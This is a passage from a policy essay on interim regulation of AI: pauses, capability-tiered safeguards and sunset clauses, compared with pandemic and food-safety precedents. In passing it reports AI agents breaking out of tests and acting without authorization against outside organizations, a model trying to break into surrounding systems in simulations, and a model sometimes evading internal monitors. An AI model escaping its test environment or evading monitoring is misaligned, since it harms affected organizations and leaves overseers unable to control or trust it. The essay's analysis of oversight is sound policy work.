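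A credible answer requires evidence that the company does not control. Doctors across the country had reported the clots directly to the government, so Johnson & Johnson could not decide which cases the committee saw. OpenAI, by contrast, chose what METR saw, and the later visits showed how much it had left out at first. Companies can fairly object that outsiders might leak trade secrets or methods of attack, and that a full investigation would take months, but reviewers can test one repair without explaining the whole incident. They could choose their own methods, spend a week trying to defeat the repair, and publish only the question they tested, the effort they made and the result.

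An identifiable person also has to make the decision and give reasons for it. In April 2021, the heads of two agencies announced the resumption and answered questions about it. The public could also see that four advisers had voted against it. OpenAI's posts about its pauses list the company as the author. Even without a new law, a developer could name the executive who authorizes a restart, preferably not the one responsible for launching products, and publish any objections from its safety staff.

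Giving the decision to a government official would make it more independent, but June's suspension of Anthropic's models showed that an official can act on secret evidence and attach unrelated conditions. The official would need to answer the same clear question and have the same duty to publish. Until a legislature creates such a role, a realistic second best is an outside reviewer whose verdict the company promises in advance to publish.

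The vaccine pause differs from OpenAI's because Johnson & Johnson could not change the vaccine in eleven days, so the agencies had to decide whether to accept a known risk with a warning. OpenAI resumed on the claim that it had repaired its defenses. Counting past incidents cannot establish that claim, because the next model may find a route that the last one missed. A successful test should therefore permit training only for the model tested, or for models no better at hacking, and the developer should repeat the test for any stronger model.

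### The fear of losing the lead

A company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals catch up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason when the company dropped its promise to stop training until its safeguards were ready. According to Coinlive's paraphrase, he told *TIME* that a unilateral promise means little if competitors press ahead. President Trump applied the argument to countries in September, when he told reporters that because the United States was ahead of China, it would not be "putting on brakes."

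The objection is strong against a long or open-ended pause, because a careful developer that stops for a year may lose both its lead and its influence over how others behave. It is much weaker against the pauses OpenAI took. A developer that is 60 days ahead and stops for six days is still 54 days ahead, and ten such pauses would use up the lead only if no rival ever stopped. OpenAI does expect to "hit pause" again, so the days may add up, but a developer that needs ten pauses in a year probably has a problem serious enough that it should not be in the lead.

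Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also halted some of its own training by early September. Developers have selfish reasons to stop, too. An agent that can break out of a test can damage its developer's systems as well as other people's, and OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

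Lasting repairs put a careful developer at a greater disadvantage than a short pause does. A six-day pause takes up less than 2% of a year. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, an expense it bears every day. A rival that skips the monitoring keeps saving that money, and its customers may never notice.

This is a good argument for making the safeguards compulsory, and OpenAI has drawn the same conclusion. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. OpenAI would benefit from a rule that makes its competitors pay for precautions it has already taken, and small developers would find them harder to afford. But the requirement would remove the best excuse for resuming too early. Part of the objection would remain,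 because a national rule would not bind Chinese developers. Still, two governments can agree more easily on a standard for ending a pause than on a decision to stop.

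## Tiered responses set off by thresholds

Before anything goes wrong, governments and developers can also agree on a tiered response, which is a set of increasingly strict measures, each tied to a threshold. Governments used tiered responses to COVID-19, and the largest AI developers have written them into their safety policies. If people settle in advance how strict to be at each level of danger, then when a danger appears they only have to agree on its level.

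### How the tiers work

A tiered system needs a regularly measured indicator, thresholds that divide the readings into tiers, a measure for each tier, and rules for moving up and down. In the hospital case, the regulator might pay testers to attack the model every week and record the share of attempts that get past its safeguards. If fewer than 5% succeed, no measure applies. From 5% to 20%, the developer must switch off code-writing for anonymous accounts, and above 20% it must suspend the model. The regulator could derive these thresholds from the expected cost of each measure.

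Readings that hover around a threshold can switch a restriction on and off repeatedly. Suppose the results over ten weeks are 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 4, 6, 4, 4 and 4%. If the restriction follows the latest reading, it starts and ends three times, which makes it hard to plan around. If the regulator instead requires three readings in a row below the threshold before relaxing, the restriction starts in week 2 and ends in week 10. This is more stable, but users lose code-writing for eight weeks rather than three.

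Requiring several good readings also protects against a lucky result. Suppose each test has a 30% chance of missing a real problem. A single good reading is then weak evidence, but the chance of three misses in three tests is only 2.7% if the errors are independent. However, the rule can prolong a restriction unnecessarily. If the developer has fixed the problem but one test in five still gives a false alarm, getting three good weekly readings in a row takes almost five weeks on average.

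A regulator can get a similar effect by setting a lower threshold for relaxing than for tightening, as a thermostat does. It makes sense to tighten quickly and relax slowly when the harm is irreversible. If the restriction could bankrupt a small company, the regulator also has a reason to wait for a second bad reading before tightening.

### The week the WHO's committee was divided

In January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) had only one formal alarm for a dangerous outbreak, the "public health emergency of international concern". The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after hearing from a committee of experts, under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. The WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) records that the committee met on January 22 and 23 to discuss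 a new coronavirus in China.

The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, said that half of the members wanted an emergency declaration, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Four Chinese cities locked down the same day. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the committee was still divided and that he was "not declaring" an emergency that day (The Star, 2020).

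The committee complained about the "restrictive binary nature" of the choice and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Members who thought the outbreak was serious but the evidence was thin could only recommend a full alert, which might lead governments to close borders and disrupt trade, or recommend against one.

Tedros declared the emergency a week later, on January 30. In that week, confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700, partly because China was testing more people. It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. A declaration lets the WHO issue temporary recommendations, but governments don't have to follow them, and many did little in February even after the declaration. A lower-level alert on January 23 might have given health ministries an extra week to prepare, or they might have ignored it too.

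### A higher alarm instead of an earlier one

At its second meeting, the committee again asked WHO to explore an intermediate level, preferably without reopening negotiations on the treaty. Governments did reopen the treaty, but they added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", instead of an intermediate one. The amended regulations took effect on September 19, 2025.

A pandemic emergency must meet four conditions. A communicable disease must spread widely within several countries, exceed the capacity of their health systems, and cause substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk of each is enough. It must also require rapid and closely coordinated international action. The new level is a type of public health emergency of international concern, so the Director-General can declare it only after finding that the conditions for the older level are also met.

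Governments added the top tier because the first alarm over COVID-19 did not prompt a fast response. According to Think Global Health, the regulations did not define a pandemic when the disease emerged, and both the WHO and its members were slow to respond. Many governments acted only in March 2020, around the time Tedros began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force. The amendment defines the word and sets a procedure for using it.

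The new level would not have helped the divided committee, because members who doubted that the outbreak justified the old alarm would have been unlikely to recommend a stronger one. The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to act before a disease has spread widely, but somebody still has to judge the risk from early and incomplete reports. The new level also does not apply to every country, because the United States formally rejected the amendments and a few other countries opted out, according to South Centre (2025).

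### What England's tiers did to transmission

England introduced three tiers of restrictions on October 14, 2020, to avoid a second national lockdown. Regional rules were attractive because infection rates varied so much. In late October, about one person in 45 was infected in the northwest, compared with one in 200 in the southeast, according to a survey cited in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*. The tiers lasted only three weeks before the government imposed a second lockdown.

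In *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021) estimated each tier's effect on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. They estimated weekly R for 310 local areas from cases, deaths and blood surveys, then separated the effect of the tiers from a national trend whose strength could vary by area.

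| Tier | Main rules added | Effect on R | R where it would otherwise be 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups of at most six; pubs and restaurants close at 10 p.m. | None detected | 1.30 |
| 2 | No mixing of households indoors | 6% lower | 1.22 |
| 3 | Residents stay in the local area; many pubs and bars close | 23% lower | 1.00 |

R averaged 1.3 just before the tiers began, so only the top tier was strong enough to stop a typical local epidemic from growing. An area in tier 2 would probably have needed tier 3 soon afterwards, with more infections by then. Laydon and colleagues estimate that if every area had been in tier 3 when the lockdown started, R would have been below 1 in 93% of them, compared with 29% in reality.

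Tier 1's rules could have been useful despite this finding, because the limit of six people had applied nationally since September 14 and much of its effect was already part of the trend. Average R fell to 1.1 within two weeks of the tiers' introduction, but some of that fall was also part of the trend, since transmission had started to decline in late September.

Three weeks of data were too few for the analysis, so the researchers worked out which tier each area's earlier restrictions would have matched and applied those labels back to July 1. This gave them nineteen weeks of data, but it leaves out any effect of the announcement. The results are associations. People in the worst-hit areas may have become more careful on their own, and the model can only partly correct for that. The model also assumes that a tier can't increase transmission. It treats the estimates of R as exact, so the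 published range for tier 3, from 21% to 25%, is too narrow.

The study is still good evidence that the lower tiers were too weak for the conditions of that autumn. A government can choose a sensible indicator and act on it promptly, yet achieve little because it never checked whether each tier's measures were strong enough.

England also left much to negotiation. Ministers published no fixed numbers that would move an area to a higher tier, and they argued with Greater Manchester's leaders for days about tier 3 and the money that would come with it. Italy's system combined 21 numerical indicators, according to *Is a tiered restrictions system an effective intervention for COVID-19 control?*, a study of Portugal's tiers that reviews the evidence from other countries. A formula like this leaves officials less to argue about during an outbreak, though with 21 indicators they have a lot to settle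 beforehand.

### Safeguards for models that nobody could clear

AI developers base their tiers on what a model can do. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The policy required the higher level unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards.

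The safeguards were narrow in scope. Filters blocked detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not answers to ordinary chemistry questions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave Anthropic's secure systems. The weights are so large that copying them at that speed would take a thief a long time. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but it set no date for deciding.

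OpenAI made a similar choice on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it argued that several small improvements could together cross it.

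The argument is sound, because a developer that waits for a dramatic jump between two models may never see one. The test results were mixed. Seven outside experts found that ChatGPT Agent could cut days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could set back a partly trained user by months. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median PhD scientist. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary label the following month.

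Both companies could take this precaution without much disruption. Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", and most customers never ask for help with a pathogen. If a company cannot rule out a danger, it makes sense to switch on a filter that few people notice. The same trigger is much harder to accept when it would halt development.

### What became of the two frameworks

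In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that unilateral promise. It now publishes one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

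The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy requires no delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the most dangerous. It does say Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

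Competition was one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also argues that no company could meet the highest levels by itself. It cites RAND's finding that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by writing easier requirements for those levels, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic is right that an impossible requirement would have amounted to a permanent ban on its own research. But that was foreseeable in 2023, and a company that drops a promise shortly before it would become expensive to keep gives governments little reason to rely on the next one. The ASL-3 safeguards have lasted better. Anthropic has improved them since 2025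 and promises to maintain protections at least as strong.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before either precautionary decision. It had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

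OpenAI first acted on its top tier, "Critical", in August 2026, when it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level of hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it, after Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

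So "Critical" led to a few weeks of delay and stronger safeguards. OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards were enough. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. Monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release, had therefore become less reliable as the model became more capable.

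In August, OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. On November 18, it published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). One safeguard stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

### Readings that come too late

Infections take days to appear in case counts and longer to appear in hospitals, so health officials choose tiers based on old information. AI developers face a worse delay. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

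An authority can compensate for delays in testing and installing safeguards by setting a lower threshold. Suppose that a score of 100 on some test would be dangerous, that scores rise by 20% a month, and that new safeguards take two months to install. If the developer tests every three months, up to five months can pass between a score just below the threshold and working safeguards. The threshold then has to be 100/1.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 40. If the developer tests every six months, the gap can be eight months and the threshold has to be about 23. Many models that score 23 will be harmless, so slower testing leads to more unnecessary restrictions, or to more danger if the threshold isn't lowered.

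Anthropic's first policy had a safety margin of this type. In October 2024, the company replaced it with informal forecasts because it could not confidently calculate the right size for the margin. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter one left too little time to improve the tests. Better tests may be worth a longer wait, but only if the threshold is lowered enough to allow for it. If a model can do damage during internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July, even a perfect check just before release comes too late.

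### Thresholds that a company can move

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so readers can see how often the thresholds have moved. In 2024, it decided that if a model reached the original threshold for copying itself and surviving without human help, the company would run more tests instead of automatically adding safeguards. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It revised or clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July.

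Some of these changes were reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew enough to write thresholds that would still make sense three years later. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the main danger from weapons-related abilities came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and only rarely from an employee stealing the model. It has also added thresholds, including one for models that could help a state's weapons program.

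Outsiders can't easily tell a correction to a threshold from an exemption, especially when the change comes a week before a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain major changes to their frameworks, but the developers still decide what to change. OpenAI's clause about rivals is another problem, because the least careful company could in effect raise the threshold for the others.

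The WHO's alarm, by contrast, is too hard to change. No single government could rewrite it, and amending it took more than five years from the committee's first request to the day the amendments took effect. A compromise for AI would let developers revise thresholds for future models but hold any model already in training to the old ones. If a company believes an old threshold is mistaken, it could publish the model's results under both versions and ask an outside reviewer to approve an exception.

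### Tests that every model passes

A threshold is useful only if the test shows which side of it a model is on. ChatGPT Agent scored above the average human expert on a set of virology questions that OpenAI used in 2025, but so did GPT-4o, a much weaker model from the year before. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

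Suppose an authority thinks that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models pass a test. If only 10% of harmless models pass it, a pass raises the probability of danger to about 70%. If 90% of harmless models pass, it raises the probability only to about 21%. Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those passes don't show that the risk is high.

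A rule that applies the stricter tier whenever a company can't rule out danger then puts every new model in that tier. This is tolerable for filters, but for more burdensome measures it recreates the WHO's problem of a single alarm, except that this one is always on. Anthropic has responded by asking for a strong overall argument that a model is safe instead of a score on a particular test. That is more flexible, but Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's.

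A regulator could instead set a separate response level for uninformative test results. If a model passes every existing test and nobody can say what that means, the developer would keep the cheaper safeguards, limit the number of new users, and pay for a harder test by a fixed deadline. The committee in Geneva wanted a similar level in January 2020 for dangers that might be serious but that nobody had yet measured well.

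## Expiry dates, renewal and measures that never end

A deadline changes what people do only if missing it has consequences. Interim measures can have three kinds of date, which people often confuse. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review date requires an authority to reconsider the rule, but the rule stays in force if the authority doesn't. A deadline for evidence requires somebody to deliver a study or test result, but missing it has no consequence unless the law sets one.

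Suppose the laboratory in the hospital case is late and the regulator's staff are busy with another incident. Under a sunset clause, anonymous accounts get code-writing back on day 31, even if the bypass is as dangerous as the researchers feared. If the order has a review date instead, or only a deadline for the laboratory, code-writing stays off, perhaps for years, even if the bypass is trivial. The EU's restrictions on neonicotinoids had a review date, so they stayed in force during a review that took three years.

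### Gersen's argument for expiry

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that lawmakers who face a new and uncertain risk should normally pass laws that expire. Formally, a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if lawmakers do nothing, but this difference matters a great deal because repealing a law takes so much effort. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, which Alexander Hamilton defended because it would force members of Congress to debate the army again and vote on it in view of their constituents.

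Gersen expects expiry dates to help lawmakers learn in three ways. First, lawmakers know more at the second decision than at the first, so they are more likely to choose the right policy. Second, they decide again after the initial fright has faded, when they are less likely to overestimate the danger, as people tend to do when it has just been in the news. Third, lobbyists have to return when the law is up for renewal, and lawmakers may then punish a company that misled them earlier. Venture capitalists use a similar method when they pay a start-up in stages and keep the right to stop.

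The point about lobbyists is especially relevant to AI because developers have so much of the evidence. But the argument holds only if lawmakers eventually find out when a company has misled them.

Gersen's main case study is the legislation that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. About half of the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 after an intense debate. Later events support the argument but also show its limits. In 2013, leaked documents revealed that the NSA was using one of the expiring provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that provision expired in 2015, Congress replaced it with a law that ended the bulk collection. Without an expiry date, opponents would have needed to win a repeal. But Congress had already renewed the provision several times, and many members had not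 known how the agency was using it. Legislators could likewise renew a power over AI models without knowing how it was being used, if the case for renewal rested on secret tests.

### Routine renewal, lobbying and uncertainty

Lawmakers may ignore new evidence even when they have it. Gersen concedes that Congress extended a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Congress has also let laws lapse, including a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons that expired in 2004. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm, but the evidence consists of examples rather than a systematic count. Kysar (2011) is more skeptical, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

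Every expiry date also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. Gersen replies that an interest group should be willing to spend less on a three-year law than on a permanent one, so total lobbying need not rise. Lower lobbying costs might draw in smaller groups, and Gersen admits that the overall effect is unclear. The reply is weakest when only one side can afford to lobby at every renewal. A large AI developer has permanent staff in Washington, while a small hospital that objects to a rule may be able to send only one letter.

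Uncertainty about renewal can also distort the evidence on whether a measure works. A company that expects a rule to lapse may put off an expensive change. Lawmakers then see little benefit and drop a rule that would have worked if permanent. Companies may instead rush to use a temporary tax break before it ends, which makes it look more effective than it is. Gersen therefore thinks that lawmakers learn most from temporary laws when the missing information comes from outside the law, for example from scientific research. The laboratory's test on novices in the hospital case meets this condition, because its result does not depend on how long the order lasts. A one-year rule that requires developers to install costly monitoring fails it, because developers may delay installation in the hope that the rule will lapse.

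### Three emergency designs

| | First period | Renewal | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO temporary recommendations | Three months | By the Director-General, for up to three months at a time | They lapse |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 | Two years | Ministers could extend provisions for up to six months at a time | The temporary provisions end |
| US emergency workplace standards | Until a permanent standard, due within six months | None | Unclear |

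The WHO's temporary recommendations expire soonest. The committee on COVID-19 met fifteen times before Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, and it changed its advice along the way, advising governments in January 2022 to lift or ease bans on international travel. The treaty says that recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. That limit has not worked. The WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations every three months more than ten years later. Frequent renewal is easy to tolerate because governments do not have to follow the advice.

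Britain's Coronavirus Act gave ministers powers over matters such as court hearings, schools and the detention of infectious people. Every six months, members of Parliament (MPs) voted on whether its temporary provisions "should not yet expire". The provisions continued unless MPs rejected them, so these votes were reviews, while the sunset clause was the Act's two-year limit. MPs could not amend the motion to drop one power and keep the rest. They approved the motion by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count that October.

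The votes did not end any measures, but the first one gave discontented MPs some bargaining power. To avoid a rebellion, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that MPs would, where possible, vote on new national restrictions before they took effect. This promise achieved more than defeating the motion would have, because ministers had imposed the lockdown under a different law, from 1984.

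The March 2021 vote is a good example of routine renewal. By then, prosecutors had reviewed the charges that police had brought under the power to detain infectious people and found that every one was wrong. MPs renewed the power anyway, along with everything else. Ministers gave up about a dozen other provisions that year after their own review, and in September they announced that they would end the detention power too. Most of the remaining provisions expired in March 2022. Parliament made the wider use of video links in court permanent, so the act served as a trial for that provision.

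In the United States, emergency workplace standards are meant to lead to permanent ones. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard without the usual consultation if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect at once and is also the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA must issue within six months. The statute keeps the emergency standard in force until the permanent one replaces it, but has no provision for what happens if OSHA is late. OSHA issued a COVID-19 standard for health care workers in June 2021, then withdrew most of it that December because it could not finish the permanent version in time. Nurses' unions asked a court to order OSHA to finish it, but lost. OSHA abandoned the permanent standard in January 2025.

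A second emergency standard, in November 2021, required employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated, or tested weekly and masked. It covered about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court blocked it on January 13, 2022, by six votes to three. The majority thought OSHA probably lacked the authority, because Congress had empowered it to regulate workplace dangers, and people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. The three dissenters said the danger was greater at work, where people share indoor spaces they have little control over. The ruling blocked the standard only until the courts decided the case, but OSHA withdrew it within two weeks.

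The six-month limit did not strengthen the case for the standard, because whether an agency has a power does not depend on how long it wants to use it. The majority also observed that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". It cannot be undone when a standard expires either. An authority that relies on an expiry date to justify a measure should check whether the measure's effects will also end then.

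### An interim permission that lasted 54 years

Brominated vegetable oil keeps the flavoring in citrus drinks from separating. American companies had used it since the 1920s, at about 150 parts per million. In 1970, the FDA decided it could no longer treat the oil as generally safe. It allowed up to 15 parts per million for three years to give time for longer studies, according to FDA's *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2024). In 1974, the agency made the permission indefinite so that the studies could be completed.

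Forty years later, the FDA reviewed the evidence and found no sign of a health threat from this limited use, but many of the studies were too poor to establish a safe level. The Federal Register proposal to end the permission, *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2023), explains that the permission had stayed interim because the FDA never had enough data either to make it permanent or to revoke it. The interim permission could continue without that data.

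The 2014 review left four questions open, about the thyroid, build-up in the body, brain development and reproduction. Government scientists studied the thyroid and build-up first, because a bad result on those would let the FDA act without the more complex studies. This is a sensible way to plan research during any interim measure. The results, published in 2022, showed thyroid changes in male rats at every dose. The researchers estimated that fats containing bromine could remain in the rats for up to 587 days after the rats stopped eating the oil. The FDA revoked the permission effective August 2, 2024, and gave companies another year to comply.

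An expiry date would have worked well here. Safe substitutes had long been available, and the EU and Japan did not allow the oil in drinks. The FDA estimated that the change would cost the whole industry $6.6 million to $16.6 million in the first year. If the permission had lapsed in 1973, companies would have had to pay for good studies or switch to a substitute. Nobody knows how much harm the delay did, and it may have been small. California banned the oil in October 2023, a month before the federal proposal.

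### Choosing what happens by default

Lawmakers can choose between a sunset clause and a review date by comparing the loss from keeping an unnecessary restriction, U, with the loss from letting a necessary one lapse, D. Let w be the probability that the restriction will prove unnecessary. If lawmakers are as likely to neglect a needed repeal as a needed renewal, a sunset clause has the lower expected loss when w × U > (1 − w) × D.

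Suppose that a restriction is 80% likely to be unnecessary, that keeping it needlessly would cost $10 million a year, and that losing it wrongly would cost $100 million. The expected cost is $8 million for keeping it another year and $20 million for letting it lapse, so it should continue until somebody reviews it, even though it is probably unnecessary. Wrongly ending the permission for the soft-drink additive would have cost little, which favors expiry even if the additive was probably harmless.

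An organized industry can get lawmakers to act more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. That is a reason to set the default, whether a measure lapses or continues if lawmakers do nothing, against whichever side is better able to get it changed.

### A three-year freeze on state AI laws

An expiry date can also limit a ban on regulation. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also leave laws of general applicability in force, and that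 the override would end after three years unless Congress reauthorized it.

The draft would displace California's law on training-data summaries, which xAI had failed to block in court. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks under federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that CAISI, the federal center that tests models, would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

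The states would get their power back after three years unless Congress renewed the override. The expiry date is a real concession to the states because developers that wanted to keep the override would have to persuade Congress to renew it, whereas the states would have to persuade Congress to repeal a permanent one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation still called the override a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms.

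Carson has a good point about the length. A three-year freeze that began in June 2023 would have started before Anthropic published its first safety policy and ended around the release of Fable 5. It would have prevented California and New York from passing their safety laws. Some of the damage might also outlast the freeze, since *After the sunset* shows that a temporary law can still affect how people behave after it expires. State legislators who have dropped a bill and lost the staff who understood it may not start again. Congress could reduce the problem by letting states act on dangers identified after it passed the override, or by ending the override early if CAISI missed a deadline for its standards.

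Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models. It would also let the government issue emergency orders, which it would have to justify at an expedited hearing. Federal officials could use no other power to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which would close the gap left by the "kill switch" bill. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by October 1.

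### The EU's postponement

The European Union has postponed duties it had already enacted. The AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed the rules to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed by a year to August 2, 2028. According to the law's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that bans on certain uses and the duties for general-purpose models still apply.

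The European Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available, with a latest date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They picked the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the rules cannot start early even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates give companies certainty, which helps them plan products. But the Commission's version would also have given them at least six months' notice, and it could have protected job applicants sooner.

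If nobody acts, the rules begin on December 2, 2027, whether or not the standards exist. That default favors the people the rules protect. But companies that have won one postponement may expect another and put off preparing, as Gersen predicts. Their lack of preparation would then become an argument for more delay.

For some products, the postponement could last much longer than sixteen months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the product safer. The exemption should matter less for AI software that companies update often.

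### How long a measure on AI should last

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after it opened GPT-5.6 to the public, so a three-month order that named only GPT-5.6 would not have covered its successor. An order about a flaw should therefore also cover the developer's later models until tests show that they don't have the flaw.

The right length for an interim order depends on how long it takes to produce the missing evidence. If a test takes ten days, a repair two weeks and a decision one week, the order should last about a month. The regulator would have to renew a one-week order before the test was finished, and could put off the test if the order lasted six months. The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted only eighteen days, but it had no expiry date.

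Renewal should become harder each time. The regulator could renew an order once by publishing what it had learned since the order began. After that, an outside panel would have to agree that the new evidence justified more time. The order should lapse if the regulator had learned nothing because it never ran the test. But if the developer had prevented it from learning anything by withholding records, the order should continue until the developer handed them over, so that developers could not end a restriction by refusing to cooperate.

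Congress takes months or years to pass a bill, and Texas's legislature holds a regular session only every other year, so a law that expired every few months would either lapse by accident or be renewed without debate. A better arrangement is to grant the power for two or three years and limit each order under it to a month or two. When the law came up for renewal, lawmakers could examine a dozen finished orders and see how many had led to a repair, how many had been unnecessary and which developers had misled the regulator.
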